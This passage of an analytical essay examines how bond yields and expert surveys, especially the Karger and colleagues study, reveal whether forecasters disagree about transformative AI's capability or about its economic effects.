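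So good news about AI lowered yields, whereas the argument of Chow and colleagues suggests that it should raise them. Christensen and Rudebusch also found a decline. Their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around 26 releases. This only partly confirms the result, because they used largely the same releases and the same bond market.

In the standard model, a fall in yields means that investors expect less growth, more uncertainty or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi could rule out a change in the chance of an extreme outcome as the only cause, because the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed at long maturities. Extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect that ratio.

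The simplest model gives implausible numbers. If changes in expected growth explain all of the movement in interest rates, each AI release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, which is most of normal American growth. It is hard to believe that investors saw one impressive AI system after another and concluded that the economy would nearly stop growing.

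Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

- AI may mainly enrich people who are already wealthy and who save much of what they gain. Their extra saving would push rates down.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The evidence for this is weak, because the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases.
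- AI may hurt the people who buy safe bonds even as it makes the economy grow, so that they want to save more.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an analysis by the large bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors require for holding long bonds. That half reflects a greater willingness to hold long bonds, so it is weak evidence of the growth investors expect.

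The paper's interpretation has changed with the data. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post with the abstract of an earlier version, answers the question in its title with "No". That version covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and emphasised lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 revision concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because the releases it studies move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. This conclusion seems fair as long as "seriously" means only that investors think AI could matter for the whole economy.

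### Saving for a share of AI's wealth

Chow and colleagues assume that people who expect AI to succeed will save less. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a reason to save more. In his model, households that own more wealth when transformative AI arrives get a larger share of what it produces, so each household tries to build up wealth before then.

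In this model, saving and interest rates rise together, although more saving usually lowers rates. Owning capital brings its normal return plus a claim on future AI wealth, and people want that claim enough to accept a lower normal return. Lenders don't get this claim, so borrowers have to pay them a high rate to compensate. If households share AI's output in proportion to their wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for AI wealth.

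Actual rates are far below that. Investors may not expect transformative AI to arrive soon, or they may not expect wealth to determine who benefits. In a post about the paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, Maresca adds that even if transformative AI never came, people would end up consuming more because the extra saving would give the economy more capital.

A later paper by Maresca gets the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may become poorer, for example because their work is worth less.

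The bond example shows how such fears can hide optimism about AI. A 10% chance of 20% growth adds 0.35 points to the yield. If bond buyers also see a 10% chance that their own consumption will not grow at all for 30 years, the yield rises by only 0.06 points. Raising that second chance to 15% would push the yield slightly below its level without AI. Safe bonds are most valuable to people who might lose out, so fear of losing out strongly affects bond prices.

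Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to the newsletter publisher Blockworks. If expected AI success can either raise or lower interest rates, economists cannot infer the probability of success from bond yields without first assuming who will gain from AI.

### Doubts that yields cannot tell apart

Even if the standard model is right, yields reflect only the chance that AI will make bondholders much richer. For that to happen, AI must become capable enough and its use must then transform growth. Suppose one group of investors sees an 80% chance of the capability and a 25% chance that it would lead to 20% growth, while another group has these two probabilities reversed. Both groups see a 20% chance of 20% growth, so both would require about 0.74 percentage points of extra yield. Bond prices would therefore be the same whether investors mostly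 doubted the technology or its effects on growth.

The same rise in yields can also reflect either likely moderate gains or unlikely extreme ones. A 50% chance of 4.5% growth, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, would raise the yield in the example by about one percentage point, as would a 26% chance of 20% growth. An economist who expects very capable AI to face many bottlenecks might therefore predict the same interest rate as one who thinks AI will probably fail but would transform the economy if it succeeded.

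Investors may also not have thought much about AI's long-run effects. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds largely to match payments they have promised to make, whatever they expect from AI. The reaction to model releases suggests that investors are not ignoring AI completely, but they can react to a release without having a considered view of the next 30 years. Share prices are no easier to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

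## The case that forecasters differ mainly over AI capability

Bond yields combine investors' views of AI's capability and of its economic effects in a single number. The two are easier to separate in published forecasts, because forecasters usually state some of their assumptions. In October 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2035 with those of AI insiders, people who work at AI companies or closely with them. Most of the economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and most of the insiders expected 3 to 30. Cunningham concluded that the gap comes from how much AI progress each group expects, since many economists in effect assume none.

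### How the assumptions point to capability

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) compares forecasts by the AI capabilities they assume. He writes that most academic forecasts do not allow for any growth in capabilities. He cites the estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, which he describes as "just extrapolating out from existing capabilities". He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that include AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, economic growth reaches 18% a year, and in Epoch AI's GATE it reaches 30%.

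Korinek and Suh's result is the best evidence for his view. They are economists and use a task-based model, as Acemoglu does, but when they assume machines can learn to do every task, they get a growth rate that would be high even among insiders' forecasts.

On this view, the two groups need not disagree about economics. Goldman Sachs, for example, forecast an extra 1.5 points a year after assuming that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale and leaving out physical and outdoor jobs. An insider who expects AI to reach level 7 and control capable robots could replace those two inputs, keep the rest of the method and get a far higher figure.

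Both forecasts allow for some improvement in AI. Aghion and Bunel let AI get cheaper, and the Penn Wharton forecasters let the saving per task rise over time. But neither allows for much progress in AI learning to do new kinds of work.

Forecasts can also differ widely for reasons other than expected AI capability. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's mostly because they measure exposure differently and expect cheaper computing. In another forecast on Cunningham's list, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Those workers produce about 60% of output, so the gain is 18% over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. They add another point a year for faster innovation. More than a third of their 2.8 points therefore comes from an assumption about research, which another economist could reject while expecting equally capable AI.

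### Different measures, countries and periods

The forecasts do not all measure the same thing. The table shows eight of them, including one from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

| Forecast | Points a year, as Cunningham lists them | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
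| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP over ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in the G7 countries most exposed to AI |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity in the ten years after widespread adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | Output, if AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth under full automation |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Total growth of the world economy by 2035 |

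The OECD's lower figure is 0.25 points in its 2024 paper and 0.4 in its later paper because the first measures TFP growth and the second measures labour productivity growth. In the 2024 paper, 0.25 points of TFP growth already corresponded to 0.4 points of labour productivity growth. The IMF's shorter period also matters, because the same total gain over five years instead of ten doubles the annual rate.

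Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts once businesses have widely adopted AI, so much of the gain could come after 2035. The BIS assumed a productivity gain, partly on the basis of Goldman Sachs's figure, rather than forecasting one, so the two figures should not count as independent evidence.

The highest figures, by contrast, overstate AI's effect. They are total growth rates, and two or three points of each would probably happen without AI. Korinek and Suh's 18% also applies only after full automation. Cunningham reports that GDP in their forecast triples over 15 years, which is an average of 7.6% a year.

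Correcting for all this would change some forecasts by a factor of two or more, enough to reorder the economists' estimates but not to close a gap between 1 point and 10 points.

A more serious difficulty is that many insiders describe what could happen, while most economists give a central estimate. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the coming decade "could see" growth of 30% a year and beyond. Someone whose median forecast is 2% could agree with that claim. Even Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, has said that he does not personally predict average American growth of 30% over the next ten years. Part of the gap in Cunningham's comparison is therefore the difference between what economists expect and what insiders think is possible.

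### Planning around capability

If capability is the main unknown, a government should prepare for several levels of it. Korinek (2023) made this case in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, an article in the IMF's magazine. He took three scenarios from his work with Suh (business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five) and gave each a probability of more than 10%. He urged policymakers to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three, and to have teams of experts update the probabilities regularly. He also suggested small basic incomes that governments could increase if AI displaced many workers.

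If the three scenarios cover every possibility, his estimates imply that the chance of AGI within 20 years is above 20%. That is high enough to justify checking whether a pension system would survive it. But the chance of business as usual could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which is too wide a range to base a budget on.

The scenarios also cannot show that capability matters more than other factors, because the underlying model varies only when, if ever, machines can do all human work. Korinek himself lists obstacles that could delay AGI's effects after it becomes technically possible, including regulation, chip shortages and a preference for human judges and priests.

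This kind of planning requires a clear description of each level of AI capability. Cunningham complains that people use "strong AI", "transformative AI" and "AGI" without a standard definition. He thinks the best concrete measure is the length of task a system can complete, which the AI evaluation organisation METR estimates. An economist could then ask what would happen to wages if AI could do a task that takes a person a month.

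His favourite measure is how fast the best technology becomes more cost-efficient, as with transistor density, corn yields or file compression. Many of these have improved steadily for decades. If AI becomes useful for research, they should start to improve faster, probably before employment changes. This would measure what AI achieves in use rather than capability alone, so slow adoption could hide a very capable system.

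Cunningham also wants more theory, and compares the current effort to collecting COVID samples without studying how epidemics spread. He discussed paying a couple of dozen economics students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the best. That would at least make later forecasters less dependent on the same few estimates.

The Threshold 2030 conference had already tried to organise economic thinking by AI capability. Thirty economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston in October 2024 to consider three levels of AI in 2030. At the lowest level, AI was a better version of existing chatbots. At the middle level, it outperformed people on 95% of well-defined tasks but still needed oversight. At the highest level, it outperformed people at all cognitive work.

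For the written exercises, participants assumed that each level had arrived, whatever they expected themselves. Their accounts of the highest level included unemployment of 40%. For the numerical forecasts, they could use their own expectations, and the results were mild. According to Convergence Analysis, which hosted the event with the forecasting site Metaculus, participants predicted 9% fewer programmers by 2030, a 2% rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share of GDP.

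The same participants described upheaval when told to assume very capable AI and forecast little change otherwise, as Cunningham's view predicts. But writing a story about 40% unemployment is not the same as estimating how likely it is. They also expected AI to spread slowly before 2030, which would keep their forecasts mild even if they expected it to be very capable.

### Expecting capable AI but little growth

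Some forecasters expect rapid AI progress but only modest economic effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability explains most of the gap between forecasts. Moll and Imas accept that capabilities are exploding and suggest growth of 4% to 5%. Cunningham himself reports that, in October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid AI progress but relatively flat economic variables. He points out that a smooth median forecast could hide uncertainty about capabilities or disagreement between forecasters. That may explain part of the pattern, but the simplest reading is that many of these forecasters doubt that capable AI will quickly change the economy.

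Other writers explain the gap differently. Coey attributes it largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. AI Frontiers lists capability as one of three disagreements, along with whether institutions will slow AI's spread and whether AI can automate research. According to AI Frontiers, Goldman Sachs and the OECD both accept that AI does useful work, but Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever is profitable, while the OECD expects regulation, licensing and liability to slow its spread.

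Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron come closer to Cunningham. In a working paper that ProMarket summarises, they argue that economic models focus too much on current capabilities. They want economists to look instead at how fast AI spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach, but only the second is about capability.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that almost all economic studies of AI look at how much it could raise productivity and few examine what people will want from it. Two forecasters could also agree about capability and adoption but disagree about how much people will value the extra output.

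### Starting beliefs

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) begins with Cunningham's chart but traces the dispute to what people believed before they heard any argument about AI. The author, a sceptic of explosive growth, thinks these beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Economic models rarely change them. In a recent model by Jones and Tonetti, for example, growth explodes under some assumptions and stays normal under others, so readers who already find one set of assumptions more plausible have little reason to switch.

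The essay's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a verified record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median expert at 25%. The organisers shared participants' arguments and rewarded people for predicting the other group's answers, which gave each group a reason to understand the other. By the end, the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5% and the experts were still at 25%.

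A shared argument may not bring people's forecasts closer together, even if everyone reasons correctly. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Someone who starts at 5% should move to 9.5%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to about 30. The evidence would have to be 171 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not to move the first person to 90%.

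The essay also relies on a 2023 follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, but that study was about catastrophe rather than growth. In it, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

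Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They therefore largely agreed that very capable AI was likely to arrive this century, but disagreed about how long it would take to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain, which is also a question of capability. Rosenberg and colleagues found differences in worldview too. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

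The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check on growth. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, so the groups did differ over capability. But the superforecasters put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at only 2.5%. Since they gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, the chance of such growth given AI by that date can be at most 5%. For the experts, the chance of 15% growth given advanced AI this century must be at least 25%, assuming that growth that fast requires AI.

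On these figures, the groups would still differ by at least a factor of five even if they agreed that advanced AI was coming. The calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different questions that different numbers of people answered. The experts were also a mixed group. Asterisk calls them AI experts, but *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as specialists in various fields relevant to existential risk.

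Cunningham and Asterisk may reach different conclusions because they consider different time horizons. In a forecast that ends in 2035, it matters greatly whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045, so a disagreement about timing can look like a disagreement about growth. By 2100, the effects would have had at least half a century to appear in either case, so any remaining disagreement is mostly about how the economy would respond.

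People have starting beliefs about both AI and the economy, so "starting beliefs" is not a true alternative to "capability" either. In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu argued that growth had already accelerated with farming and again with industry, so another acceleration should not seem very improbable. Someone who looks only at the past century of American growth, which stayed near 2% through electricity and computers, will start with a much lower probability of another acceleration. That is a difference in starting beliefs about the economy, while a belief that machines will never match human judgement is a starting belief about capability.

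### The forecasts that nobody requested

To find out how much of the gap comes from capability, someone would have to ask each group to forecast under the other's assumption. The table illustrates this with invented forecasts, in percentage points of extra growth a year.

| | AI stays near current abilities | AI becomes far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 1 | 4 |
| Insider | 1 | 15 |

If each publishes a forecast based on the AI they expect, readers see only the economist's 1 and the insider's 15, a gap of 14 points. The whole gap would close if the insider were persuaded that AI will stop improving, but it would shrink by only 3 points if the economist were persuaded that AI will become far more capable, because the economist also expects more bottlenecks. Their views on capability would then account for all of the disagreement or about a fifth of it, depending on who changed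 their mind.

If the economist's answer for far more capable AI were 14 instead of 4, the published figures would be the same, but differing views about capability would explain nearly all of the disagreement. Cunningham's comparison cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody asked its forecasters what they would predict if someone else were right about AI. Karger and colleagues later did this by giving economists and AI company staff the same capability scenarios.

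## What an expert survey found when it separated capability from economic effect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists to forecast American growth, employment and inequality under three levels of AI progress by 2030. The economists also estimated the probability of each level and gave an unconditional forecast, so readers can tell whether their growth forecasts differ because they expect different levels of AI progress or because they expect the same level to have different effects.

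Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, whom they group together as AI experts. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take the survey, and only about 3% finished it. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 43 work on growth and technological change, 24 work on AI, and two were in a category for famous economists such as Nobel laureates. These 69 economists were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. Weighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and everyone else.

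### Three levels of AI in 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional help.

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, research that used to take years takes months or days, and AI agents can match a highly competent chief executive at running a film studio. Robots do the housework in any home, faster than most people.

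The instructions told respondents to judge capabilities and leave adoption aside, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using what AI can do. A respondent could therefore consistently expect rapid AI progress and little extra economic growth.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, at 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%. The superforecasters gave slow progress a slightly higher probability, 45.0%. Individuals differed much more than the group averages did. A quarter of the economists put slow progress at 16.8% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

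Respondents were forecasting a vote, specifically which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI at that time. They also saw how 361 experts had answered a similar question in June 2025, with averages of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%. Seeing the same figures may have brought their answers closer together, which would make disagreement about capability look smaller than it is.

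### Growth under each scenario

The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025–2029** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| **2045–2049** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
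| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%, about the same as what the economists forecast if AI progress is slow. The economists therefore seem to expect AI to add about half a percentage point a year.

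They expect growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This may be partly because the growth question covers the five years to the beginning of 2030, whereas the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth would happen before AI reached the level described. If growth were 2% a year through 2028, it would have to reach 8.7% in 2029 to average 3.3% over the five years.

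The forecasts for 2045–2049 do not have this problem, and the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress is still only 3.5%. Their uncertainty is wide, with the median economist seeing a 10% chance of growth above 7% in those years and a 10% chance of growth below 1%.

At the economists' median growth rates, the economy in 2050 would be about 40% larger with rapid progress than with slow progress. That is a small difference, given that AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work. In the simple bottleneck calculation with an elasticity of 0.5, making only about 16% of tasks free would raise output by that much. Bottlenecks alone therefore cannot explain the forecasts unless they are much tighter than most models assume.

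Slow adoption explains more of it, at least at first. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours at the beginning of 2030 and in 62% by 2050. In their written explanations, economists most often cited the decades that earlier technologies such as electricity took to raise productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues report in their summary that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

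These reasons mostly concern economies and institutions, so better AI benchmark results alone would probably not change these economists' minds. Some of the reasons are weaker for 2050 than for 2030, though. A power plant that takes ten years to build can delay growth in the 2030s, but it is a poor reason to expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s.

### Work, income and wealth

The scenarios make a larger difference to the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The economists' median forecasts are:

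| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unconditional | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They start from a rate of 62% in February 2026, which falls by 7 points with rapid progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress. Applying the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million adults gives about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

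This comparison treats the whole fall in the slow scenario as unrelated to AI. The researchers acknowledge that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a clean estimate of what AI causes. The Congressional Budget Office projects a rate of about 62% in 2050, so the economists expect a much smaller workforce than official forecasters do, even if AI progresses slowly. The 55.0% figure also depends heavily on the weighting, since the economists' unweighted median for rapid progress in 2050 is 58.0%.

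The median economist expects unemployment of 6% in 2050 with rapid progress and 5% with slow progress. Unemployment can stay that low while participation falls because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. AI experts expect 8% with rapid progress.

Economists also expect rapid AI progress to make the typical household richer, but the wealthy to gain more. If progress is rapid, they expect workers to receive 45% of business output in 2050, compared with 52% if progress is slow and about 55% in 2025. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of national wealth, up from 71% in 2023, and the median household to have a real income of $100,000, about $8,000 more than with slow progress.

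### How rapid progress changes the value of policies

Respondents also estimated how six policies would affect growth and participation by 2030, first unconditionally and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives the economists' median estimates in percentage points, with the unconditional figure first.

| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
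| Retraining support | +0.1, then +0.2 | +0.5, then +1 | 71.8% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 62.3% |
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3, then +0.2 | 0, then 0 | 55.8% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0, then 0 | −2, then −2 | 37.4% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 30.5% |
| Guaranteed federal job | 0, then 0 | +1, then +2 | 13.7% |

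Economists expect retraining and guaranteed jobs to keep twice as many people in the labour force if AI progress is rapid, though several worried that AI might automate work faster than people could retrain. The federal AI programme is the only policy whose expected benefit shrinks under rapid progress. One economist thought the programme would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, and that benefit disappears when respondents already assume rapid progress.

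The differences in growth are too small to support strong conclusions. Under rapid progress, the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 3.0% if none of the six policies passed, but it had been 3.3% when the question did not mention policies. They thought all six policies were unlikely to pass by the end of 2026, so the two answers should have been almost the same. The 0.3-point gap between them is larger than any change in the table's growth column.

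Karger and colleagues asked whether respondents supported each policy without specifying a scenario, so their survey cannot show whether economists who oppose a basic income now would still oppose it if AI could do most jobs. Of the general public, 47.9% favoured a basic income and 57.1% a job guarantee, even though the public's growth forecasts were close to the economists'. Better forecasts would probably not settle the disagreement between the two groups over these policies.

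### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Karger and colleagues broke down the variance of economists' growth forecasts to find out how much capability contributes to their spread. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose someone picks an economist at random, then picks a growth rate from that economist's forecast in proportion to its probability. For 2025–2029, growth rates picked this way have a variance of 2.23, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.49 percentage points.

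The calculation requires a full probability distribution from each economist. Karger and colleagues had asked for low, middle and high estimates of growth, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress, and they fitted a bell curve to each set. They then worked out the distribution of growth without rapid progress that would make the two curves consistent. This method combines slow and moderate progress into a single scenario.

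The variance has four sources. The last column converts each into a typical size in percentage points of growth.

| Source of variance | Share of total | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| An economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3 |
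| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 5.1% of the variance (the bottom two rows, which add up to 5.2% because of rounding). Almost all of this is each economist's own uncertainty, not disagreement between economists. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%, so about 98% of the disagreement between economists concerns AI's effects.

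Disagreement about capability contributes so little because it can affect growth forecasts only through the difference in growth between the scenarios. The published shares imply that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and that rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth. A typical difference of opinion about capability therefore changes an economist's growth forecast by only about 0.08 percentage points (0.08 × 1).

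Respondents disagree much more about economic effects, even though they all read the same description of AI. About 23% of the economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 if progress is rapid. This group's median forecast for participation in 2050, also with rapid progress, is 46.6%, compared with 58.0% among the other economists. The superforecasters are even more divided. The ten who expect fast growth forecast participation of 30%, while the rest forecast 59%.

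Across the five outcomes that Karger and colleagues analysed, disagreement about capability accounts for at most 0.5% of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 or 2050. Disagreement about effects accounts for 7% to 40%, and that share is largest for participation in 2050.

### Why the capability share is so small

The median forecasts are enough to reproduce the 5.1%. Slow and moderate progress together have a probability of 0.86, and their average growth rate is:

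(0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6) ÷ 0.86 = 2.33

When there are only two possible scenarios, the variance between them is the product of their probabilities times the square of the gap:

0.86 × 0.14 × (3.3 − 2.33)² = 0.113

Dividing 0.113 by the total variance of 2.23 gives 5.1%, which matches the published figure. The exact match is partly luck, because the published calculation uses means rather than medians. For 2045–2049, the same method gives 2.9% for economists, while the published figure is 5.3%.

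Combining slow and moderate progress hides some of the uncertainty about capability. If they count as separate scenarios, the average growth rate is 2.47% and the variance between scenarios is:

0.386 × (2.0 − 2.47)² + 0.474 × (2.6 − 2.47)² + 0.14 × (3.3 − 2.47)² = 0.190

That is still only 8.5% of the total. The gap between the growth rates matters far more. The formula squares the gap, so doubling it quadruples the variance between scenarios.

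The next table shows what would happen if everyone expected faster growth from rapid progress. It keeps the probability of rapid progress at 14% and doesn't change economists' uncertainty or disagreement about growth within each scenario. The last column is approximate because it uses the rounded 0.3%.

| Growth with rapid progress | Share of all variance due to not knowing the scenario | Share of disagreement that is about capability |
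|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 29% | 12% |
| 6.5% | 50% | 26% |
| 10% | 77% | 54% |
| 15% | 90% | 76% |

If rapid progress meant 15% growth, uncertainty about capability would account for 90% of the variance, with no change in the probability of rapid progress. That figure holds only if nothing else changes, but someone who expects 15% growth would probably be less sure of it. Raising the standard deviation in the rapid scenario from about 2 points to 5 would lower the share to 79%.

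Karger and colleagues explain their method with a similar example involving two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8% growth if AI progress is rapid and gives that a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of around 2% otherwise. With these numbers, 89% of the variance lies between the scenarios, and disagreement about capability is more than three times as large as disagreement about economic effects.

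The more a forecaster thinks AI capability would change the economy, the more uncertainty about capability matters to their forecast. An economist who expects 3.3% growth from very powerful AI can reasonably treat AI timelines as a minor issue, while for someone who expects 15% they are almost the only issue. Neither can use the 5.1% to persuade the other, because it already includes the economists' view of how much powerful AI would raise growth, which is what the two disagree about.

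The conditional forecasts are therefore better evidence than the variance shares against Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree mainly about capability. If economists expected modest growth mainly because they doubted AI's progress, their forecasts should have jumped when they had to assume rapid progress, but the median rose only to 3.3%.

### Comparing economists with AI experts

The variance shares describe disagreement among economists, whereas Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders. The two groups' survey forecasts for 2045–2049 allow a rough check of that comparison. The table combines each group's median growth forecasts with its average probabilities.

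| | With economists' probabilities | With AI experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.6% | 3.7% |

If the economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities for each scenario, their expected growth would rise by about 0.02 percentage points. If they adopted the AI experts' views of how each scenario would affect growth, it would rise by about a full point. These averages are approximate because they combine medians, and the groups' own unconditional medians are only half a point apart. But the two groups' probabilities are so similar that no reasonable way of averaging would make beliefs about capability the main difference between them.

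The AI experts in the survey are much more moderate than the insiders in Cunningham's comparison, so this finding settles less than it may seem to. The experts' median forecast under rapid progress is 5.3%, while most of Cunningham's insiders expected AI to add between 3 and 30 points a year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views of AI progress. Even their rapid scenario may describe weaker AI than those people expect.

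### Capability disagreement in the wrong category

Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI's effects is about capability. The clearest case arises because their calculation combines slow and moderate progress. Two economists may both give rapid progress a 10% chance, while one gives slow progress 70% and the other gives it 20%. They disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress, but the calculation treats the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about effects.

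The published quartiles give a rough idea of how much this matters. They suggest that the economists' probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points, and growth is 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress. If the three scenarios were kept separate, disagreement about capability would account for between 1% and 2% of the variance instead of 0.3%. Disagreement about effects would still be several times larger.

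Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different things under the same scenario. Each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so one respondent may have imagined rapid progress with excellent robots and another with clumsy ones. Each scenario also covers a range, so one respondent may have imagined AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress and another AI far beyond that. The researchers think such differences had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This is better evidence that respondents imagined similar robots than that they imagined AI similarly far beyond the threshold.

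The problem is more serious for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios stop at 2030 and respondents had to imagine the next twenty years of AI progress. One economist wrote that AI would probably reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 under every scenario. Another could assume that slow progress before 2030 would stay slow afterwards. Their forecasts for the slow scenario would then differ because they expect different AI in 2050, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. The survey can't show how often this happened. The 2050 results are therefore weaker evidence about the source of disagreement than the 2030 results, even though AI has more time to affect growth by 2050.

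### Why extreme forecasts may be missing

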